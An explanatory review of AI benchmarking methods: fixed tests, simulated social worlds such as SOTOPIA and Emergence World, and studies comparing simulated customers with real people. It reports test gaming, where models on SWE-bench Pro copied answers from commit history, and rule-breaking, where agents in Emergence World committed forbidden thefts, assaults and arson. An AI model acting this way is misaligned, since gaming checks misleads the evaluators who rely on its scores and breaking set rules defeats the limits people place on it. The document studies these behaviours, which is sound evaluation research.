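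The method needs no answer key, and a new edition requires only new text. But it applies only to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and a customer-service agent's ability to handle a refund depends heavily on that training. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out earlier copies of a text, and that their texts will become training data.

### A fixed test of reliability

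Fixed tests usually measure whether a model can do something, but not whether it does it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures both. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but require the same reasoning.

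Each model answers every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

This is 1 when c = 6 and 1/3 when c = 5. Multiplying the values for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96 percent but a family score of 33 percent.

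The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but their average family score was 86 percent. The family score, which is stricter, also separates models that look similar on the single-try score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the family score.

Inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right about 70 percent of the time, but its family score was 92.4 percent because most of its errors came from a few questions that it got wrong on nearly every attempt. Across all 18 models, consistent failures of this kind accounted for roughly half of the shortfall, and variation between attempts accounted for the other half.

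Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong, so the results do not show how often models fail at everyday tasks. People answered only the original questions, once each, and got 90.8 percent right, so there is no human score to compare with the 86 percent. The test shows that a fixed set of questions can measure reliability, at least for single replies without tools. It also shows that keeping the questions fixed does not guarantee an exact rerun. Before the main evaluation, Google had withdrawn Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the trial models, and was sending requests for it to a newer model, so nobody could test the original model again.

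### The failure of SWE-bench Pro

The hardest case for advocates of repair is SWE-bench Pro, a failed attempt to improve on SWE-bench Verified with longer and more realistic programming tasks. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, when it gave up on the older test. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation.

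The retraction came after mid-June 2026. By then Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. When the firm switched to another test, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

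For its audit, OpenAI used an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

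Some tests required details that the task description left out, and some descriptions were misleading. In one task from the OpenLibrary project, the description specified one space, but the hidden test required two. Other tests were too lax, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers put 9.4 percent of the benchmark in that group, and the agents put 4.1 percent there.

The best model's score of 80.3 percent means it passed about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks remain after removing the 200 that the agents and researcher rejected, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests could explain about 30 of those. As with SWE-bench Verified, the score does not show how the model passed the rest.

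These faults were public long before the retraction. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a LessWrong user posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which relied on Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks. Lax tests were the most common problem. One task required a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another task, the project's original tests contained a mistake, so a correct solution would fail.

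### Tasks that experts write

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that SWE-bench Pro's faults arose because its makers took the tasks automatically from the histories of software projects. The solutions to the public tasks were therefore already online, and the projects' programmers had written the tests to check one particular change, not to judge every valid solution. OpenAI draws much the same lesson and calls for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models. If those developers write the tasks privately and other experts check them, the answers will not already be online and the marking is more likely to be fair.

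Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a step in this direction. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the criteria for judging whether they would accept a model's code, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 percent on an earlier version, so the test is far from saturated. Expert criteria do not prevent leakage, though, because the projects' code is public. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how its benchmark ranks models.

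Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) deals with leakage by licensing private code from companies, but its benchmark has only ten tasks, which limits its coverage. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and scaffold, running each one eight times on every task. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8 percent of its 80 runs. If all ten tasks were equally hard, the standard error would be about 5 points. If the model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, it would be about 15 points, because repeating a task would add no information about how the model does on other tasks.

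Newly written items can be faulty too. Kelly and colleagues wrote 315 families of questions for their exam and kept 136. They dropped 64 after a human trial because too few people could answer the original question. Of the 251 that passed, they dropped another 115 (46 percent) because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, unfaithful variants or problems with the automatic marking. These were short questions that most people could answer in a minute or two, and programming tasks take much longer to check.

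Keeping tasks private also makes outside checks harder, and if every task is private, outsiders have to trust the test-makers' own checks. The LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro was possible because anyone could read the public tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on a cleaner subset.

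Kelly and colleagues compromise by publishing 112 of their questions and keeping 432 private. Models rank almost the same on the public questions as on the whole test (correlation 0.97). But an outsider could not reliably estimate the error rate of the private questions by checking the public ones, because the public ones are not a random sample. Within each category and difficulty level, Kelly and colleagues picked the families whose original questions best separated strong models from weak ones, and a question with a wrong answer key is unlikely to do that well.

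## The case for tasks in simulated societies

Private question banks and expert-written tasks can keep answers away from models, but a fixed question cannot test how a model deals with someone who reacts to it, such as a buyer. *AgentSims* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing models in a simulated town instead. The model would control a resident with a goal, and its score would be the share of tasks in which it reached that goal.

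Lin and colleagues had three complaints about fixed tests. First, most tests consisted of single questions and answers, so they could not show how a model follows instructions over a long conversation or handles other people. Second, training sets had grown so large that they were accidentally including test items. Third, there was no good way to grade open-ended answers. Counting the words shared with a reference answer no longer worked, human raters were expensive, and a judge model such as GPT-4 favoured certain features of a text and could not grade models better than itself.

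They argued that tasks in a town would solve all three problems. A resident who has to win over a neighbour needs many abilities at once, including understanding language and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The events of a task depend on what the other residents do, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data, though this needs testing. A program can record whether the resident reached the goal, so the scoring doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

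The case for simulated societies rests mainly on coverage, because test designers can partly address two other complaints about fixed tests. Keeping question banks private reduces leakage, and grading is a problem only for open-ended questions, whereas most benchmarks rely at least partly on exact matching.

### A town built for testing

The idea of the town came from Generative Agents, a 2023 project by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who filled a simulated town named Smallville with 25 characters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it worked. Each character had a persona and a growing record of its experiences. The scaffold retrieved relevant memories, periodically had the model draw broader conclusions from them, and used both to plan the character's day. These steps let characters keep daily routines, gossip and organise group activities. Characters without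 them lost coherence within hours of simulated time. Park and colleagues wanted believable behaviour, so they gave the characters no task to pass or fail.

AgentSims adapts this design for testing. Its planning module breaks a goal into subtasks, checks the memory for progress and chooses the next step. The memory module stores each day's experiences in a database and retrieves the relevant ones, for example when the character meets someone it knows. The tool-use module records which operations have worked on which equipment.

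Equipment makes up the physical world. A building is a collection of items such as stoves, desks and shop counters, each with a description and a function that determines what happens when a character uses it. The function can be ordinary code or a language model. If a character tries to get tea from a stove, the code might return "Meaningless operation", while a language model might generate an explanation that stoves do not supply tea. The character can then try something else. Researchers can build a town through a game-like interface, or replace one of the modules to see how much it contributes.

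Lin and colleagues proposed two tasks. In one, the tested model is a newcomer at a workplace where GPT-4 plays colleagues with a strong desire to bully new staff. The test is whether the newcomer can understand its colleagues' emotions and improve their opinion of it. In the other, the tested model is the mayor of a town whose residents GPT-4 plays. It has to recruit new residents, replace outdated policies and put up buildings as problems arise. Researchers measure how often it succeeds at different levels of difficulty.

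The paper demonstrates a platform and reports no scores for any model. Its workplace task also fits poorly with the argument for objective scoring. GPT-4 plays the colleagues, so its output determines whether they have come to like the newcomer, which means it is again acting as a judge. The mayor's task could avoid this if the goal were something a program can count, such as the number of residents with jobs.

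Lin and colleagues concede that fixed tests isolate abilities better, because a pass rate on simulated tasks can hardly measure mathematical reasoning, for example, and does not show why a model succeeded or failed.

### Conversations with private goals

SOTOPIA, the environment with the antique chair, appeared later in 2023 and did produce scores. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 90 scenarios and 40 characters, then checked them by hand. Each character has a personality, an occupation, moral values and a secret. The relationship between two characters determines what each knows about the other at the start. Friends see everything in each other's profile except the secret, and strangers see nothing. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

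A character can earn 0 to 10 points each for reaching its goal, behaving believably and gaining new information. Effects on the relationship and on the character's finances are each scored from −5 to 5. Scores for keeping secrets and obeying social rules range from −10 to 0, because Zhou and colleagues treat both as minimum requirements that earn no credit.

In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 7.62 for reaching its goals, GPT-3.5 averaged 6.45, and two open models, Llama-2-70b-chat and MPT-30b-chat, averaged 5.38 and 4.10. Zhou and colleagues then tested people on the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 when it was paired with a person, while people averaged 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with one another. This selection probably made the gap between people and GPT-4 larger than it would have been on all 450 tasks.

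The transcripts suggest some reasons for the gap. In one bargaining task, GPT-4 had a target price of $454 and opened at that price, so any concession would take it over its target. A person with the same target opened at $400 and often settled below the target. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn against 16.8 for people, partly because it kept restating what the other side had just said.

Current models do much better, though their scores are hard to compare with those from 2023. *SocialRL* (2026) reports an average goal score of 7.99 for GPT-5.5 on SOTOPIA-hard. Zhou and colleagues gave that name to their 20 difficult tasks, but it now often refers to a set of 70, as in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026). The models playing the other characters have also changed. GPT-5.5 scored 8.77 when it interacted with the small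 model Qwen3-8B and 6.95 with a copy of itself.

Scores for reaching goals now barely distinguish models on easier tasks. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted situations from SOTOPIA and had 13 models interact with Qwen3-8B. Twelve scored above 9 out of 10 for reaching their goals, with GPT-6 Astra highest at 9.75.

### Scoring what characters do

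A program can check the outcome of some social tasks, much as a state check does for a flight booking. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level*, scored where characters went and when. Their benchmark, STSS, runs in an extended version of Smallville with 10 to 12 background characters. In one task, Isabella has to get five guests to a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe at 7 pm. The program counts how many turn up on time and divides by the number expected. The other tasks work in a similar way:

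| Type of task | Templates | What earns the points | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with extra planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public activity | 10 | Guests at the right place and time | 0.590 | 0.759 |
| Appointment | 5 | Both characters do the agreed activity together | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| Inviting companions | 5 | Companions who join the host | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| Online activity | 5 | Participants at the right time | 0.614 | 0.686 |
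| Asking for help | 5 | Errands that others carry out | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| All tasks | 30 | | 0.399 | 0.550 |

The last column shows results with an added module, in which the model writes a plan for the social task and reminders for each conversation. Without the module, Isabella invited a neighbour to a party "tomorrow" but gave no time, whereas with it she gave the time and place and asked him to bring friends. GPT-3.5 with the module scored 0.431, slightly above GPT-4 without it, so STSS measures the scaffold at least as much as the model. Wang and colleagues ran the simulations only once because of the cost, and there were only five appointment tasks, so a rise from 0 to 0.4 means two more successes.

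One failure shows both the value of scoring actions and a problem with it. GPT-4 controlled an agent named Wolfgang, who persuaded several friends to exercise with him at Johnson Park at 6 am. Most of them did not wake until 7, so he failed. A judge reading the conversations would have passed him. But GPT-4 lost points because of when the friends woke, and GPT-3.5 controlled the friends.

Kang and colleagues found a way to check outcomes with fewer resources. In one of their 180 scenarios, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should review her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't, but only Maya knows whether she can attend. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one such private fact, and no plan is right in both, so an agent that makes the same offer each time must fail at least once. After the conversation, each character separately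 fills in a form stating what they agreed. A program checks that the two forms match and satisfy both characters' private conditions, and a judge model checks that the conversation supports the stated agreement.

The 13 models differ widely by this standard. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 20.4 percent of tasks, GPT-6 Astra in 80.8 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 82.5 percent. Of the conversations that a judge model had rated 8 or higher for reaching the goal, 36 percent failed the check. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly better goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but succeeded in only 52.1 percent of tasks. With 240 tasks per model, chance is very unlikely to explain this 30-point gap. The ratings are still informative, since their rank correlation with the success rates across the 13 models is about 0.78. But they can hide large differences, so Lin and colleagues were right to want a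 check on outcomes.

### Groups of characters

Most of these tasks are conversations between two characters. In *AgentSense*, Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024) used film and television scripts to build scenes with several characters, each of whom can have several goals. They removed identifying details from 245 scenes and gave each scene five different casts, for 1,225 scenarios. To check for leakage, they asked 11 models to name the original script. The models succeeded in 3 to 7 percent of cases.

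Three judge models vote on whether each character reached its goals. GPT-4o reached 88.4 percent of them, Qwen2.5-14b reached 88.1 percent, and the larger Qwen2.5-72b reached 87.7 percent. Either these models were about equally good at the tasks, or the scenes were too easy to show a difference between them. Goals that involved competing or resolving a conflict were the hardest, and models tended to overestimate their progress on them.

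AgentSense also tests whether a model can infer what other characters are hiding. After the conversation, the model answers multiple-choice questions about their private information. GPT-4o got 76.9 percent right. On a sample of 100 such questions, however, it got 62 percent right before the conversation, by reasoning from the scene description. Much of the score therefore reflects how well the model guesses from a written scenario, which a fixed test could measure equally well.

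*How Social is It?* (Wu, Xiong and Deng, 2025) tests a model as an assistant that serves everyone in a group and has to decide whom to address next. The scenarios come from news stories and have nearly seven characters on average. At a parents' evening, for example, the assistant might ask the parents of a successful pupil for advice before speaking to the parents of one who is struggling.

The score combines four rates. Let r₁ be the share of responses in the required format, r₂ the share of those that choose the right person, and r₃ and r₄ the rates at which the model's first remark and its longer conversation beat a reference reply. The published scores follow

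score = r₁(1 + r₂(r₃ + r₄))

which has a maximum of 3. (The formula printed in the paper has an additional 1 inside the inner bracket, which does not reproduce the scores.) GPT-4 scored 0.701 × (1 + 0.732 × 1.36) = 1.399, and people scored 2.149.

Wu and colleagues conclude that people keep a clear advantage in complex social scenes, but nearly four-fifths of the gap between people's score and GPT-4's comes from formatting. The scoring rule multiplies everything else by r₁, the rate of following the required format, which was 0.701 for GPT-4 and 0.996 for people. If GPT-4 had matched people's r₁ and kept its other rates, it would have scored 1.99. The same rule put Qwen2.5-7b ahead of Baichuan2-7b, 0.855 to 0.522, although Qwen chose the right person only 26.6 percent of the time and Baichuan 62.4 percent.

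The transcripts are more informative about social ability. When GPT-4 had to give a pupil's family bad news, it described the situation briefly, then moved on to more hopeful topics. People who had to buy food on a budget went straight to the salesperson and asked about prices, while models tended to ask again about details they already had.

### Worlds that a language model runs

Programming a town takes a lot of work, and each new kind of task needs more code. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) had a language model run the world instead. A text file lists the objects in a scenario, their current state, the actions available and what each action returns. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the file and works out the result each time the tested agent acts. Its results were 98.6 percent consistent when Sirdeshmukh and Wetter repeated identical sequences of actions.

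Their 205 scenarios take place on a simulated phone and test whether an agent meets needs that the user has not stated. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's earphones so the two can share a podcast, one earbud each. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent has to send the full sound to both ears, correct a volume balance that favours one side, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound setting changes. The user mentions none of these extra steps, but the agent can discover them by checking the settings. The agent has no other characters to talk to, so the scenarios test considerateness more than conversation.

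GPT-5.2-pro did best of 16 models, meeting every requirement in 48.3 percent of scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter rewrote scenarios to make them harder and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the figure is not evidence that leading models would fail half of ordinary requests.

Their method depends on keeping the world small. Each scenario has three to five objects and at most 50 steps, and the file specifies what every action does. *World Agent* (2026) tested whether language models could keep a world running with less ready-made structure. Scores fell as the researchers removed more of it. The models were worst at checking causes and effects, and none could reliably predict the state of the world 48 time units ahead. A town like the mayor's, where a bad policy may take months to do harm, would need more of its rules written in ordinary code.

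### Societies that run for weeks

A model that does well in one social conversation may do worse over several. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) joins episodes so that characters have a shared history. Models with a simple memory module became worse at reaching their goals as the episodes went on, while people did consistently well.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from the exam format. It left ten agents to live together in a simulated town for 15 days. The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. Agents can vote only at the town hall, for instance, and a proposal needs 70 percent approval. Agents must act to earn energy and die if it runs out. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the simulation includes tools for all three.

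Akkil and colleagues ran five such worlds. A different model controlled all ten residents in each of four worlds, and the fifth had a mixture. The crime figures, which come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, count successful assaults, thefts and acts of arson:

| Model controlling the residents | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
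| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |

No single indicator is a good guide to how well a society did. GPT-5-mini's residents committed almost no crimes, but they failed to do what they needed to survive and all died within a week. Claude's residents cast 332 votes, 98 percent of them in favor, which Akkil and colleagues interpret as rubber-stamping. They use 11 indicators and do not combine them into a score.

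Residents that Claude controlled committed crimes in the mixed world, although none had done so in the all-Claude world. This is the most interesting result for the coverage argument, because a test of one model on its own could not have shown it. It also means that a resident's conduct depends on more than its model, so it is hard to say what a model's score in such a society would measure.

The ten residents of each world influence one another, so together they count as one observation. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the general pattern held, but their detailed figures come from one run of each. They say they did not design the study to rank models, and Emergence AI calls the system a simulation platform, not a benchmark. To observe what happens, they gave up the goal and pass rate that Lin and colleagues wanted.

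One way to reintroduce measurement is to test the agents separately. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a society of 50 agents that was run repeatedly, for about 700 simulated hours each time. At 11 points in each run, the researchers copied every agent with its memories and tested the copies outside the world, so the tests could not affect the rest of the run. Over time, the agents' contacts narrowed to lasting pairs.

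### Whether social tasks rank models differently

These environments let researchers observe behavior that a fixed test item can't show, such as an opening bid at the target price, an invitation that leaves out the time, or an otherwise peaceful model that steals when grouped with badly behaved agents. It is harder to show that they measure an ability that fixed tests miss. If they do, some models should rank higher on social tasks than their fixed-test scores would predict, and others lower.

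A fixed test can cover social topics such as tact or empathy without a simulation. *NICE* (2026) tests social intelligence with 137 fixed items. Each item describes a situation and asks the model to rank three responses from best to worst. Experts supplied the correct rankings. Like the bicycle question, however, such a test measures only whether a model recognises a good reply.

Zhou and colleagues gave an early example of two models ranking differently on fixed tests and in a simulated society. Llama-2-70b-chat matched or beat GPT-3.5 on several fixed tests of language understanding, but scored more than a point lower at reaching goals in SOTOPIA. It often dropped its persona or failed to move the conversation forward, which they suggest is because it had less training on conversations with people. They also warn that some of the fixed-test scores may come from versions of GPT-3.5 other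 than the one they tested in SOTOPIA.

The reasoning models OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do far better than GPT-4o on hard mathematics, but they scored slightly lower than GPT-4o for reaching goals in SOTOPIA. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) reports scores of 8.09 for o1, 7.92 for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.19 for GPT-4o. On the hard tasks, GPT-4o led o1 by 0.32 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 0.77. GPT-4o also played the other character throughout, so only GPT-4o was dealing with a copy of itself, which may have raised or lowered its score.

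*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) examined which abilities underlie benchmark and game scores. Results in interactive games correlated better with tests of emotional intelligence and theory of mind than results on fixed question sets did, as we would expect from the coverage argument. The paper describes its analysis as speculative, however, because good tests of these abilities in language models do not yet exist.

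*SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate human behaviour, provides evidence on the other side. Models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so knowing what people tend to do seems to come with general knowledge. But a model that predicts people well could still deal with them badly. For example, it could know that most buyers start with a low offer and still offer its own target price first.

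Differences in ranking can also be noise. Suppose researchers run a test twice on the same models, and let its reliability be the correlation between the two sets of scores. If random errors in two tests are independent, the correlation they can expect to see between the tests is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities. If a social test has a reliability of 0.6 and a fixed test 0.95, the observed correlation will be about 0.75 even when both measure exactly the same ability. A modest correlation is therefore weak evidence of a separate social ability unless the social test is known to be reliable. STSS, with one run of 30 tasks, can't provide that assurance.

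Comparing only a few models adds to the problem. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared five models' rankings on multi-turn tasks in European languages with their rankings on fixed tests. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and averages 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.40 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.20 for Humanity's Last Exam. With so few models, unrelated rankings would produce a tau of 0.40 or higher about a quarter of the time, and the study describes its figures as not significant.

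On Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent and its successor GPT-5.1 passed 20.5 percent. The margins of error were about 6 or 7 points on each, so the difference is too large to be noise. A newer model would normally do at least as well as its predecessor on fixed tests, but the way the scenarios were filtered may have favoured GPT-5. A scenario was kept only if one of the filtering models passed it, and GPT-5 was one of those models. The paper does not list GPT-5.1 among them.

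A difference in results can also be large and repeatable without reflecting social ability. GPT-4's formatting errors in *How Social is It?* would probably recur on every run, and adding a planning module lifted GPT-3.5 past GPT-4 in STSS. To separate social ability from these effects, researchers would have to run the same models on the tasks several times, with different scaffolds and different models playing the other characters, and check whether the ranking still differed from the ranking on fixed tests.

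## The case for checking simulated people against real ones first

An agent's score in a simulated society measures how well it handles characters played by language models. A third group of researchers would not treat that score as evidence of how the agent handles people until someone has tested it with people too. Suppose an agent resolves 78 percent of complaints from simulated customers. If those customers are more patient and better organised than real ones, the agent may resolve a much smaller share of complaints once a company deploys it.

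Some of the people making this objection build simulations themselves. Xuhui Zhou, the first author of SOTOPIA, is also the first author of the main study behind the objection, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). "Sim2Real" is a robotics term for the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and in the real world.

### The τ-bench protocol

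Most of the evidence comes from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test of customer-service agents with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one shop task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a full-size, backlit one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no such keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

A simulated user plays the customer, following these instructions, which the agent never sees. The agent has the shop's policies and tools for looking up and changing orders, and it has to find out what the customer wants by talking. After the conversation, a program checks whether the shop's database exactly matches the one required outcome, and whether the agent's messages include whatever information the customer needed. The agent must pass both checks. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the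 agent passes if it exchanges only the thermostat, but fails if it also sends a quiet keyboard.

The simulated user doesn't grade the agent but can still change the result. If it doesn't mention Google Home, a competent agent may send the wrong thermostat, and if it explains everything in its first message, the agent never has to ask a question.

### People in place of the simulator

Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 tasks with people as the customers. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, gave them the task instructions, and had them chat with an agent that used GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task once, for 495 conversations. Then 31 language models took the customer's role with the same agent and tasks.

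The study compares simulated customers with real ones on four dimensions of behaviour. The first is communication style. GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" in 49.0 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent for people. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0 percent of people's messages and 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's. The second dimension is how much information customers give and how early. In one return, GPT-4o gave its name and postcode in a full sentence, explained that it had no order number, and finished in three turns. The person with the same task typed a name and postcode and took eight turns.

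The third dimension, clarification, covers questions and expressions of certainty or doubt. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6 percent of its messages, twice as often as people. The fourth, reaction to errors, covers emotion, accusations and changes of plan. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, whereas GPT-4o apologised and had the agent add bags to a trip between Seattle and Dallas. This dimension is the least reliable because the program counts such language in all of a customer's messages, including those that don't follow an error.

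Each dimension averages several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, that gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The User-Sim Index then combines the four dimensions, D₁ to D₄, with two other measures:

index = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + E] / 6

ECE, the calibration error, measures how much the agent's success rates with the simulator differ from its success rates with people. E measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. The top row of the table shows how closely the three groups of people matched one another.

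| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 68.8 | 0.086 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 0.139 | 59.2 |

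DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators, scoring 76.0, while people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, so we can't assume that models released since then match people.

The index is a rough guide to how much a simulator distorts an agent's score. Its formula heavily penalises small differences in rare behaviours. In a smaller experiment, people asked for clarification in 0.8 percent of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, a difference that earns a score of zero. The style dimension also counts dashes, which probably have little effect on whether an agent can complete a task such as changing a booking.

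The success rates are more direct evidence. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent, and Zhou and colleagues call these simulators an "easy mode". The 14-point difference is too large to be chance, although it comes from the simulator with the highest success rate. With four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role instructions, not to greater realism.

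### How the calibration error works

An overall success rate can hide errors that cancel out. The calibration error therefore sorts tasks into groups by difficulty, takes the gap between simulated and human success rates in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the tasks. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks are easy and 40 are hard:

| Tasks | Share | Success with simulator | Success with people | Gap |
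|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The overall success rate is 0.66 with both simulated and real customers, which hides the simulator's errors on easy and hard tasks. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.1's. A company that deployed the agent mainly for easy tasks would expect 90 percent success and get 80.

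The calibration error treats every gap as positive, so chance alone keeps it above zero. Even separate groups of people differed from one another by 0.081. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 0.086, so it predicted the agent's success with people almost as well as another group of people did, although DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote messages that were much more like people's. A simulator can therefore sound unlike a customer and still estimate fairly well how often the agent succeeds.

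Instructions meant to make a simulator more lifelike can make it less so in some ways. For 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and gave less information at the start, as people do, but it now hedged about twice as often as people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

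### The automatic check and people's ratings

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants said it had in 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check. In a third of the conversations that passed, they said the agent had been unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

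The automatic check and the ratings measure different things, so the weak relation between them does not show that the check is wrong. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent books the wrong flight. Some customers also asked for things the policy forbids, so an agent that correctly refused could pass the check without giving them what they wanted. Of the conversations that participants described as blocked by policy, 81 percent passed. Some τ-bench tasks also have known faults. A company would probably want both the check and the ratings.

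Asking a language model for the ratings instead does not solve the problem. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, and its answers also indicated much more willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly less likely than people to mark the task as completed.

### Customers in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a different agent, GPT-4o, on the shop tasks. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. They ran each simulator three times, and the 9-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. A difference this large between two agents often decides which one ranks higher on a leaderboard.

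Seshadri and colleagues then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each played the customer in four of 18 tasks. To choose the tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task, and picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The simulated average was 50 percent by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. The averages differ by about 5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, as in the example above, but the calibration error was 15.1 points.

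With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 percent. The second result is stronger evidence of a fault in the simulation, because a simulated rate of zero can only be wrong by being too low. Luck also plays a part in the first result, since an agent that normally succeeds at a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The 60 percent rate could have been wrong in either direction, although that group contains only three tasks.

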